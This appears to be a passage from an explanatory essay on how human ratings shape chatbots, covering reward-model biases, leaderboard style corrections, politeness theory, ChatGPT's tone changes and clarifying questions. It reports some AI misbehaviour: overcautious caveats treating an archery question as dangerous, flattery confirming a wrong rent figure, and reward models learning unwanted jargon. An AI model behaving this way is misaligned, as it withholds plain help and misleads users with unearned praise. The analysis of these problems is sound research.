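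For lists, the reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, and the models scored the structured version higher about as often as people preferred it. The preference for lists therefore comes from people, and reward models reproduce it fairly accurately.

On pairs that tested jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, usually because they preferred the jargon-filled or vague version. In the researchers' example of jargon, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of "helps maintain healthy blood pressure". The training data leaned slightly towards jargon, but this may have been due to other qualities of those answers, since people liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two texts. The reward models still learned to reward it, so a chatbot trained on one could start using jargon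 that raters never wanted.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding training pairs in which they had deliberately put the fault in the losing answer. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the corrected models favoured lists less than people do. People judged only 100 pairs for each feature, so small changes in these percentages may be due to chance.

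Researchers who choose features in advance can find only the tastes they thought to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the features instead. They converted the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network to describe the difference using a few of 32 features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a statistical model estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length was held constant.

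The table gives some of the effects they found, in percentage points of win rate. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors compare chatbots. In Community Alignment and PRISM, raters held conversations about values. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

| Ratings | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold type (+19) | refusing the request (−31) |
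| Community Alignment | practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | stressing sustainability (−34) |
| PRISM | neutral, formal tone (+9) | declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| HH-RLHF | direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |

Raters across the datasets consistently preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. Many other preferences conflicted between datasets. Visitors to LMArena voted strongly against refusals, while Anthropic's raters tended to favor them. Movva and colleagues examined the LMArena pairs and found that the refusal was often appropriate and the winning answer was often unsafe. Developers often train a single reward model on a mix of datasets like these, so it learns from contradictory examples.

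Community Alignment's raters tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability, probably because the topic was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these sensible choices might still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in an answer to someone who wants to know about it.

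Individual raters' preferences also differ from the average. Replacing bullet points with paragraphs lowered the win rate by 48 points in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its raters preferred paragraphs. A chatbot trained on the average would still give those people lists. The researchers could predict individual raters' choices slightly better by learning this one preference from up to 16 of each person's conversations.

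All of these effects are correlations. The study also left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems, so it can't show whether raters would choose a tidy wrong answer over a plain right one.

### Correcting leaderboards for style

The same problem is visible on public leaderboards, where a chatbot can climb the ranking by writing longer answers with more headings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site turned these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also used for reward models, but it gave each chatbot a single score, whereas a reward model scores each answer.

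LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, describes a correction. It adds terms for style to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots. Each $z$ measures how much the two answers differ in length, number of headings, number of lists, or amount of bold type. Each $\gamma$ is the advantage this difference gives an answer, whichever chatbot wrote it. The calculation estimates the strengths and the style effects together from all the votes. If long answers tend to win no matter who wrote them, the length term accounts for that advantage, so the chatbots' strengths don't include it.

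Each difference is a proportion of the two answers' combined total. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives a length difference of 20/60, or 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 20/1020, or 0.02. LMSYS then rescaled the differences to compare their effects. Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, while the three kinds of formatting had effects between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in such work, a typical advantage in length turns an even match into a 56% win rate.

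That effect is modest, but chatbots near the top of a leaderboard have such similar scores that correcting for it changed their order. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leading version of ChatGPT stayed first.

The correction can also take away credit that a chatbot has earned. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, but the formula corrects for the added length as it would for padding. LMSYS acknowledged the difficulty and hoped to run randomised trials. It also conceded that what counts as style is partly a matter of interpretation. Someone looking up how to reset a router may find a numbered list more helpful than the same words in a paragraph, in which case the list is part of what makes the answer helpful and shouldn't be corrected for.

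LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added corrections for emoji and emotional tone. With these corrections, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama version had already caused a dispute, in which LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

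These adjustments leave the votes unchanged. Movva and colleagues went further and reversed LMArena votes that had favoured unsafe answers over refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's scale, enough to turn an even match into a win rate of about 66%, and more than half of the 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Reversing up to 1,000 such votes before training a reward model raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% without lowering its other scores. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the original votes had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. Whether reversing the votes corrects them or overrides them depends on one's view of helpfulness, since the visitors had shown fairly plainly which answers satisfied them.

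### Whether ratings express preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rater's choice often may not reflect something the rater wants, contrary to the assumption so far. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people have answered questions on subjects where they had no opinion, and formed opinions on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

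Raters were also inconsistent in PRISM, where they scored answers on a 100-point scale. When one person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores were at least 15 points apart in about 20% of cases. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. It's hard to believe those scores reflected a preference. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time.

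The researchers sorted 44 such contradictions about identical exchanges and judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected an opinion formed on the spot. These proportions describe only the contradictions, so they don't show that most ratings reflect no real opinion.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on the 100-point scale, so including the others made the overall verdict more permissive. This difference suggests that the inconsistency wasn't just noise, which should have left the two groups with similar average ratings.

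The 18.6% figure comes from scale ratings of harm, not helpfulness. The comparisons that developers usually ask for may be more reliable. Part of the link between consistency and severity could be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

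Raters can each be consistent and still disagree about what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a helpful answer is informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another, and something a third can act on. Asking each rater the same question twice would not reveal this problem. There are hints of it in the datasets that Movva and colleagues compared. Community Alignment's raters preferred practical steps, whereas Reddit's users favoured anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance by 10 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because Reddit's users were voting on comments and had not been asked to judge helpfulness. If raters do differ in this way, clearer instructions would help, but collecting more ratings under the same instructions would not.

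### Why the ratings are still informative

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. The figure is compatible with fairly reliable individuals. Suppose that every pair has one better answer and that each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.73$$

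which gives a $p$ of about 0.84. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three such raters would pick the better answer 93% of the time. A reward model does something similar when it learns from thousands of comparisons, since mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel.

OpenAI chose its raters partly by how often their rankings matched its researchers' own, with a rough cut-off of 75%, which could have produced the agreement among them. The group was also fairly narrow. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. But a separate group of raters, who had not been screened this way and had produced none of the training data, agreed with one another about 77% of the time, slightly more than the first group. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so the model had evidently learned more than the quirks of its own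 raters.

Raters can also often explain their choices. Some raters in Community Alignment wrote short explanations, which Movva and colleagues had not used to find their features. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one feature that the program had detected in that pair of responses, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those it had not detected. A language model did the matching, so the exact figures are uncertain, but arbitrary choices would not produce such a gap.

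Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that some inconsistency is meaningful. A person who chooses A over B in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula represents as a lead of 1.1 points. Their objection applies mainly to questions about values and to answers the rater has no basis for judging.

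The 93% calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If most of them mistake long answers for thorough ones, a majority vote will make that mistake more reliably than any single rater, and a second group hired from the same companies will probably make it too. High agreement therefore shows that a taste is widely shared, which is good evidence of what satisfies people when they read an answer but much weaker evidence of what leaves them better off. A hundred raters comparing two corrected versions of the student's essay might unanimously prefer the more polished one without noticing that it answers the wrong question.

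## Politeness and warmth

A rater may prefer one of two answers for its manner even when both contain the same facts and advice. Linguists had explained this long before chatbots existed, and their account helps make sense of users' reactions to recent changes in ChatGPT. Since August 2025, OpenAI has made the chatbot warmer and then more restrained, and users have complained of both too much warmth and too little.

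### Face

The anthropological linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson first published the best-known theory of politeness in 1978. They built on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the favourable image of themselves that people try to keep up in front of others, as in "saving face" or "losing face".

Brown and Levinson divide face into two wants. Positive face is the wish for others to like and respect one's character, work and opinions. Negative face is the wish to be free from interruptions, orders and demands. Criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face. A correction can threaten both, because it shows that someone was wrong and presses them to change something.

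Speakers can soften these threats in different ways. Positive politeness offers approval through compliments, shows of interest and reminders of common ground. Negative politeness plays down the imposition with hedges, apologies and indirect phrases such as "if it isn't too much trouble". Speakers can also hint or keep quiet. Or they can speak plainly without any softening, which Brown and Levinson consider normal when something is urgent. For example, a speaker doesn't need to apologise before warning a stranger that the fumes from two cleaning products are poisonous.

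How much softening an act calls for depends on its weight, which they write as a sum:

$$W = D + P + R$$

$D$ is the social distance between the two people, $P$ is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and $R$ is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act to be. None of these has agreed units, so the formula is only a rough guide. An assistant talking to a stranger has roughly the same $D$ and $P$ in every conversation, so how much it softens a statement depends on $R$. $R$ is small for pointing out a typo and large for telling someone that the business they've put their savings into won't work. A chatbot that copied human manners would therefore be most indirect about serious problems, which its user most needs to understand.

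The linguist Geoffrey Leech proposed a different account of politeness, with six maxims: tact, generosity, approbation, modesty, agreement and sympathy. Approbation means favouring praise over criticism, and agreement means playing down differences of opinion. If Leech is right, politeness itself includes some tendency to praise and agree. This tendency doesn't reduce accuracy as long as it affects only the wording.

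### One correction in four manners

Suppose a user writes that their rent is $1,000 and will rise by 10% this year and 10% next year, so they will end up paying $1,200. The right figure is $1,210, because the second rise is 10% of $1,100. A chatbot could reply in any of these ways:

| Manner | Answer |
|---|---|
| Blunt | No, you'll pay $1,210. The second 10% is on $1,100. |
| Polite | It might be worth rechecking the second rise. It's 10% of $1,100, so you'll pay $1,210. |
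| Warm | Two rises in a row is a lot to budget for! You'll pay $1,210, because the second 10% is on $1,100. |
| Flattering | You're clearly great with money, and $1,200 is spot on. |

The first three answers all contain the full correction. The flattering one opens with a compliment the chatbot has no grounds for and then confirms the wrong figure.

Polite wording can also damage content, though less visibly. In the polite answer, the chatbot hedges only the suggestion to recheck. If it had written "you might end up paying something closer to $1,210", it would have hedged the figure, and the user would be less sure of a fact than they should be.

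Warmth is the degree to which an answer leads the user to infer friendliness and good intent. It can occur without politeness, as when a friend says "you muppet, you've left the oven on again", and a polite message can be cold, such as a rejection letter that thanks the applicant for their interest. Empathy is narrower than warmth because it responds to what the other person seems to feel. The warm answer about the rent includes a little empathy in its guess that two rises are a strain, though that guess could be wrong, since the user may have had a large pay rise.

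Deference means giving way to someone's standing or judgement. Suppose a user gets a figure wrong when asking a chatbot about their lease. Saying "You'll know your lease better than I do" is deferential, but harmless if the chatbot then corrects the figure. Leaving out the correction because the user sounded confident is also deference, and it leaves the user with the wrong figure.

Flattery is praise that the person hasn't earned. It feels much like a deserved compliment because both satisfy the wish for approval. A rater who doesn't check the work being praised can't tell them apart.

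### Politeness in raters' instructions

Developers usually train for politeness under another name. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation listed kindness, respect and consideration under harmlessness, alongside not promoting violence and not giving bad advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

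That question implies a particular standard of politeness. A customer assistant is a stranger whose employer wants the customer to leave satisfied, so both $D$ and $P$ are high. Raters might well have accepted a blunter answer if they had pictured a doctor or an older colleague.

OpenAI also had raters score some texts from 0 to 2 for toxicity, which it defined as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" text. This comes closer to measuring politeness, but the scale covers only rudeness, so a curt answer and a gracious one would both score 0.

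Users don't always want politeness. One of OpenAI's sample prompts sets up a "very friendly" assistant, but another sets up Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically and complains about being asked again how many pounds are in a kilogram. A rater judging Marv's next line has to reward some rudeness because the user asked for it. Politeness was therefore a default that a request could override, which fits the earlier finding that preference tuning made the model more offensive when instructed to be.

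DeepMind took a more explicit approach with Sparrow, a research chatbot it described in 2022. It wrote a list of rules, including bans on threatening statements, hateful or insulting comments, and claims to be a person. Raters judged whether an answer broke a given rule, and DeepMind trained a model to predict those judgements alongside the usual preferences. An insult therefore counted against an answer even if the rater liked the answer overall. Rules like these penalise rudeness but don't specify how friendly a chatbot should be.

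Anthropic included politeness in the 2022 version of its constitution, with a principle favouring the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues also wanted refusals that explained the chatbot's objections, because their earlier chatbot had learned to be evasive. With too much training, however, the new chatbot became too harsh in some answers and added stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The reassurance shows how optimisation can turn a kind phrase that suits one conversation into a formula repeated regardless of context.

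None of the preference datasets described so far, not even HelpSteer, scores politeness separately. How much a gentle manner counts probably depends on who is judging. In the comparison by Movva and colleagues, PRISM's raters favoured a neutral, formal tone, while Reddit's users favoured encouragement.

### What chatbots' politeness looks like

Large language models have become good at polite wording. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) compared people's replies with those of language models in constrained and open-ended tasks. Models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced the main preferences among politeness strategies that earlier research had found in people. In the open-ended tasks, human judges preferred the models' replies to those written by people, which surprised the researchers.

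However, the models used politeness somewhat differently from people. They relied too heavily on negative politeness, such as hedging and indirectness, even in positive situations where there was little to soften. Zhao and Hawkins warn that this could mislead readers. Someone who shares a poem and is told that it "perhaps works quite well in places" may reasonably conclude that it is bad, even though the hedges may not indicate any criticism.

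The study compared finished models with people, so it can't show whether preference tuning caused the habit. But the judges preferred the models' replies, which suggests that raters would do little to correct the habit.

### Measuring politeness and warmth

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2013) collected requests that Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had made to one another, and asked people to rate how polite each request was. They then trained a program to predict the ratings from features that politeness theory suggests, such as thanks, apologies, hedges, and the choice between "could you" and "can you". A word's position also matters, since "please" tends to sound polite in the middle of a request but can sound like an order at the start.

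A tool like this suits requests better than answers, and chatbots mostly give answers. It also has no information about the facts, so it would not score the flattering reply, of the four about the rent, any lower for getting the sum wrong.

Researchers studying warmth often borrow from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues set out in 2002. According to the theory, people judge others mainly on warmth, which concerns their intentions, including whether they seem friendly and trustworthy, and on competence, which is their ability to carry those intentions out. A blunt answer about rent, for example, might strike a user as competent but cold. The distinction matters for training because a developer can, at least in principle, change how friendly a chatbot seems without changing how capable it seems.

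Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) turned this kind of impression into a number. Their method uses a language model to estimate how likely a piece of text would be if a friend had said it, and how likely it would be coming from a stranger. In simplified form, the warmth of a text $s$ is

$$\text{warmth}(s)=\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{"My friend said"})}{P(s\mid\text{"The stranger said"})}$$

A text that is equally likely from either speaker scores 0. One that is eight times likelier from a friend scores about 2.1, and one that is eight times likelier from a stranger scores −2.1. (The full measure uses several close and several distant speakers.)

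The score takes little compute and needs no raters, so it is practical for thousands of answers. It measures how closely an answer resembles the way friends talk, which is not quite the same as warmth, since friends also tease, swear and complain. A false answer can score as high as a true one, so studies that use the score to test whether warmth reduces accuracy have to check accuracy separately.

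Cheng and colleagues used a related measure of how human-like a text sounds, and found that people in many settings preferred the less human-like answer. Human-like answers also tended to be warmer, which suggests that raters do not always push a chatbot towards warmth.

### ChatGPT's changes of tone

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe its standard style at launch as "clear, neutral, and adaptable". Users could instead choose one of four personalities: a sarcastic Cynic, an emotionless Robot, a warm Listener or a playful Nerd. Eight days later, OpenAI made the standard style warmer because users had found it too reserved and professional.

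OpenAI used "warmth" to mean small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start", or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. It distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, and said it had found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests. The company had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that April.

OpenAI's definition of sycophancy depends on how much praise there is and how it feels, neither of which shows whether the praise is deserved. "Great start" is short and can sound sincere, but it is false if the first draft is bad. If sycophancy means praising the user against sound judgement, the same phrase can be warm in one conversation and sycophantic in another, and a test for excessive praise may miss the difference.

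The changes that followed did not all go in the same direction:

| Date | Change that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is more conversational; new styles include Friendly, Professional and Candid |
| 19 December 2025 | Separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured |
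| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant has fewer caveats and less "cringe" |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant is more direct, with fewer gratuitous emoji |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant sounds more natural in everyday conversation |

From August to the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced several new models but no further change to the warmth of written answers.

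GPT-5.2 drew opposing complaints about its tone. OpenAI said at release that the Instant version kept the warmer tone of GPT-5.1. Eight days later, when OpenAI added new personality settings, Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that users were already unhappy with the model's tone, and recommended the settings to anyone who found ChatGPT "rude or sassy". TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* also described them as a response to GPT-5's lack of warmth, though its writer would have preferred sliders to a choice between more, less and default. By March, OpenAI had conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant could be overbearing. It had changed the model's tone twice since the settings appeared, so the two sets of complaints may concern rather different versions.

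### When reassurance is impolite

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes the March change in more detail and prints old and new answers to the same questions. In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant opened its answer with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI calls this opening unnecessary and unhelpful.

The theory of face explains the problem with this sentence. It is warm and appears to offer approval, but the user never suggested that they were broken. By denying it, the chatbot implies that they might be, which mildly threatens the positive face it was trying to protect. Phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath", which OpenAI also cut back, similarly threaten negative face, because they give an order to someone who may already be calm.

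Unwanted caveats can be read the same way. Another user asked for help calculating trajectories for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to explain the physics but first explained at length why it couldn't help anyone hit a real target. This caveat treated the user as a possible danger, however courteous the wording. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance.

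Much of what OpenAI removed to reduce "cringe" was presumption about what users felt or intended, rather than warmth. A user could object to that presumption and still want a friendly chatbot, and a single setting from less warm to more warm can't express this preference.

OpenAI also slightly overstates its improvement when it says that GPT-5.3 Instant goes straight to the answer about dating, without the reassurance. The new answer begins with the claim that many people struggle, including smart and attractive ones, and that there usually isn't anything wrong with them. It later includes the claims that dating there is harder for "high-quality people" and that the user might not be the problem. The wording is less personal, but the chatbot still has no evidence about this user's role in the difficulty. By the standard of the rent example, the new answer has moved some of the comfort from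 tone into content, where it is harder to notice.

### Whether users disagree about tone

Users probably want different amounts of warmth, but the changes of default are weak evidence for it. OpenAI received complaints of coldness after one update and of gushing after the next, which would also have happened if everyone wanted the same moderately friendly chatbot and OpenAI kept overshooting. The people who complained are also not a random sample of users, and OpenAI has not published how many there were.

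The settings are somewhat better evidence, since a company has little reason to offer both "more" and "less" if everyone wants the same thing. Figures for how many people choose each option would settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't released them. The only available figure is the Nerdy style's small share of answers, and OpenAI withdrew that style in March 2026, saying it wanted to simplify the options and improve quality.

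Not every change of tone reflects a new round of preference tuning. OpenAI labelled the January change a "system prompt update". A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, so a company can rewrite it quickly without retraining the model. For most of the other changes, OpenAI didn't say which method it used. ChatGPT's history is therefore much more useful for studying what people dislike in a chatbot's manner than for working out what the model learned from raters' comparisons.

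Settings offer a way around the problem of averages, since someone who wants a brisk chatbot can choose one. Users can also describe the manner they want in their own words. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the limit on these custom instructions from 1,500 characters to 5,000 for paying users.

### Other languages, other manners

In the same post that announced the less "cringe" tone, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT could still sound stilted or overly literal in some languages, such as Japanese and Korean. These languages are hard for a chatbot because the verb form in nearly every complete sentence shows how formal the speaker is being towards the listener, which depends on their relationship. An English speaker can say "the shop is closed" to either a friend or a judge, while a Japanese speaker would normally use different verb endings for the two.

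Brown and Levinson presented their politeness theory as universal, and other scholars have disputed this ever since. Matsumoto argued in 1988 that negative face, with its stress on personal freedom, fits Japanese poorly because Japanese speakers attend more to their place in a relationship. One of her examples is a standard greeting that literally asks the other person to treat the speaker well. Under the theory, such a request is an imposition that needs softening, but in Japan it is good manners because it acknowledges that the speaker depends on the listener.

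Indirectness isn't always polite. Hints are the most indirect kind of request, but when Blum-Kulka (1987) asked speakers of Hebrew and English to rate requests, neither group considered hints the most polite. A hint makes the listener work out what the speaker wants. A chatbot that overuses hedges may likewise become less polite as well as less clear.

InstructGPT could learn very little about such differences from its training data. About 96% of its prompts were in English, and OpenAI thought the true share might be 99% or more. If the ranking data had the same mix, at most about 1,300 of its 33,000 prompts were in other languages. OpenAI found at least 20 of those languages, so each had an average of 66 prompts or fewer. None of the raters who answered OpenAI's survey reported being Japanese or Korean. The examples in the instructions about users in other countries concerned the meaning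 of words, not manners.

These figures are from 2022, and OpenAI has not published equivalent ones for current models. The underlying difficulty would remain even with a much larger group of raters, because training can nearly eliminate the response a minority prefers. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a hedged correction and 20% prefer a plain one, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. With $\beta$ at 1, the exact solution keeps the raters' four-to-one split. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the hedged version becomes about a million times as likely as the plain one.

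A reward model can avoid this if something in the prompt, such as its language, indicates which norm applies. With enough comparisons in Korean from Korean raters, a model could learn Korean manners without changing how it scores English replies. This is harder when people with different norms share a language. A user in Manila and a user in Sydney may both write in English and expect different things from a correction. Unless they mention where they are, or the chatbot already has that information, the reward model has no basis for treating their questions differently.

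## Using the context of a conversation

The information a chatbot has about a user affects the substance of its answers as well as their tone. Suppose someone asks "Is ibuprofen safe?" without mentioning their age, the intended dose or any other medicines they take. The right answer depends on all of these.

People use "context-awareness" for several ways a chatbot could fill gaps in a user's message. It might keep track of earlier turns. If a user asks about ibuprofen and mentioned ten messages ago that they take warfarin, which slows blood clotting, the answer should take that into account, because ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding. The chatbot might also infer what the user meant but didn't say. Someone who asks about ibuprofen probably has a headache and wants to know whether they can take some now. It might also adapt to stored information about the user, such as a note from last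 month that they are pregnant.

A chatbot can have one of these abilities without the others. It might find the note about the pregnancy and still respond with a history of the drug. Inference is the hardest of the three to test, because people leave so much out. When one person asks "Are you coming out tonight?" and another replies "I've got an exam at nine", the reply means no, although it doesn't mention going out. A chatbot would need users to spell out every request if it couldn't make such inferences, but it would often answer questions nobody had asked if it made them too freely.

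### Guessing, hedging or asking

If neither the conversation nor stored information fills the gaps, the chatbot can guess. Asked whether a medicine is safe to take, it might reply, "Yes, at the dose on the packet." This gives most healthy adults a correct answer immediately, but it is dangerous for a user on warfarin, who can't tell that the answer assumes they take nothing else.

The chatbot can also hedge. "It's safe for most people, but check with your doctor" applies to everyone, so it tells users little about their own case. A more useful hedge names the main exceptions, such as blood thinners, stomach ulcers, kidney disease and later pregnancy, so that users can check whether any apply to them. This works if the list is short and users recognise their own case, but someone who takes warfarin may not think of it as a blood thinner.

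Or the chatbot can ask who the ibuprofen is for and what else they take. If the user replies, the next answer can fit their case. But replying takes time, and most people who ask about ibuprofen would have been fine with the guess. Asking makes most sense when the missing fact would change the answer and a mistake would be serious. A chatbot can also combine the two by naming the exceptions and then asking whether any applies.

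### Raters who can't ask the user

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation gave raters some reason to prefer clarifying questions. Ouyang and colleagues' examples of helpful behaviour included asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing and explaining what is confusing about it. The items on users in other countries and on invented context also gave raters reason to penalise careless guesses. A rater could fairly mark down "Yes, at the dose on the packet" for assuming that the medicine is for an adult who takes no others.

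But "Is ibuprofen safe?" is a clear question with important details missing, not a confusing one, so the instruction about clarification doesn't obviously cover it. Raters had to guess whether the missing details mattered, because they couldn't check with the customers who had written most of the requests.

For training, the researchers asked raters to infer the user's intention as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Skipping these prompts kept arbitrary judgements out of the data, but it also removed many of the requests best answered with a clarifying question, so the model had fewer examples from which to learn when to ask one.

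The reinforcement learning step made this worse, because each round ended as soon as the reward model had scored a single answer. A clarifying question therefore earned no extra reward, even if it would have led to a much better answer in the next turn.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that chatbots tend to assume one interpretation of an ambiguous request because raters see only the next turn when they give their preferences. These raters can't easily judge what a clarifying question would achieve, and may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer. In the paper's example, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini each settled on one meaning of "football" without checking. OpenAI had used the same word to warn its raters about users in other countries.

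Movva and colleagues' comparison of preference datasets supports this suspicion. In Anthropic's 2022 data, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised an answer's win rate by 7 points. If the increase is from 50% to 57%, direct advice has a reward lead of 0.28. Under the exact solution of the training objective, with $\beta$ at 0.1, direct advice would become about 17 times as likely as the clarifying question.

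### Fewer checks of understanding

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reports an experiment that separates the effects of preference tuning from those of imitation. The researchers trained Mistral, an open model, by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation, and saved versions along the way. They had each version replay conversations and recorded its grounding acts, the things people do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking what someone means.

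They measured how well each version's grounding acts matched people's with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Suppose a person and a model each check their understanding in 20% of turns. Even if they choose those turns at random, they will agree 68% of the time, mostly on turns where neither checks. If they actually agree 84% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

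Imitation had no clear effect on $\kappa$. During preference tuning, $\kappa$ fell, with an average correlation of −0.79 with the number of training steps. The researchers also examined Archangel, a set of released models that other researchers had trained with several methods, and again found fewer grounding acts after preference tuning, for every starting model and algorithm they looked at.

Preference tuning in the Mistral experiment started from the imitation version with the highest $\kappa$. The best of several noisy scores is often partly luck, so some decline was likely anyway. But luck would explain a single drop better than a decline that continued with training, and it wouldn't explain the similar results for Archangel. Although the models are now old, this is unusually direct evidence that preference tuning itself can make a chatbot less likely to check what the user means.

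### Giving questions credit for what they lead to

The problem seems to be how raters compare answers, and Zhang and colleagues tested a different method. They let the conversation continue before anyone chose the better response. A simulated user replied to each clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and the question received credit if that answer was the one the user wanted.

Because different people can mean different things by the same words, they simulated several users for each request. For $k$ users, the score of a clarifying question is

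$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i]$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ wanted and $\hat{y}_i$ is the one they ended up with. Each match counts as 1 and each miss as 0. A direct answer gets the same kind of score, except that every user receives the same answer.

In the ibuprofen example, the method might use ten simulated users, nine of them healthy adults and one on warfarin. Answering "yes" is right for the nine healthy users, so it scores 0.9. Asking about other medicines scores 1.0 if the model then answers all ten correctly, which makes it the preferred response. Asking how bad the headache is would still score 0.9, since it doesn't help to identify the user on warfarin. Zhang and colleagues preferred the direct answer when scores were tied, which discourages questions that don't improve the answers.

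They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 acceptable answers each. Compared with training on ordinary preferences, the method improved the match between the models' answers and the answers users wanted by 4% to 5%, and made the models 3% more accurate at judging when a clarifying question was necessary. These gains are modest, but they suggest that preference tuning can also teach a model to ask clarifying questions, provided the comparison includes the turn after the question.

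The simulated users were more cooperative than real ones. They always replied if the question made sense to them, whereas a real person with a headache might give up. The score also gives all mistakes equal weight. Wrongly telling a user on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe counts the same as naming the wrong year for a football final, so a medical version would have to weight some mistakes more heavily. When the researchers assigned preferences, they allowed a direct answer to contain only one interpretation, so they didn't test a hedged answer that names the exceptions, which might have satisfied all ten users in a single turn.

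### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Asking for missing details helps only if the chatbot can combine the reply with what came before. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six tasks such as writing code and solving school mathematics problems, split each into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn.

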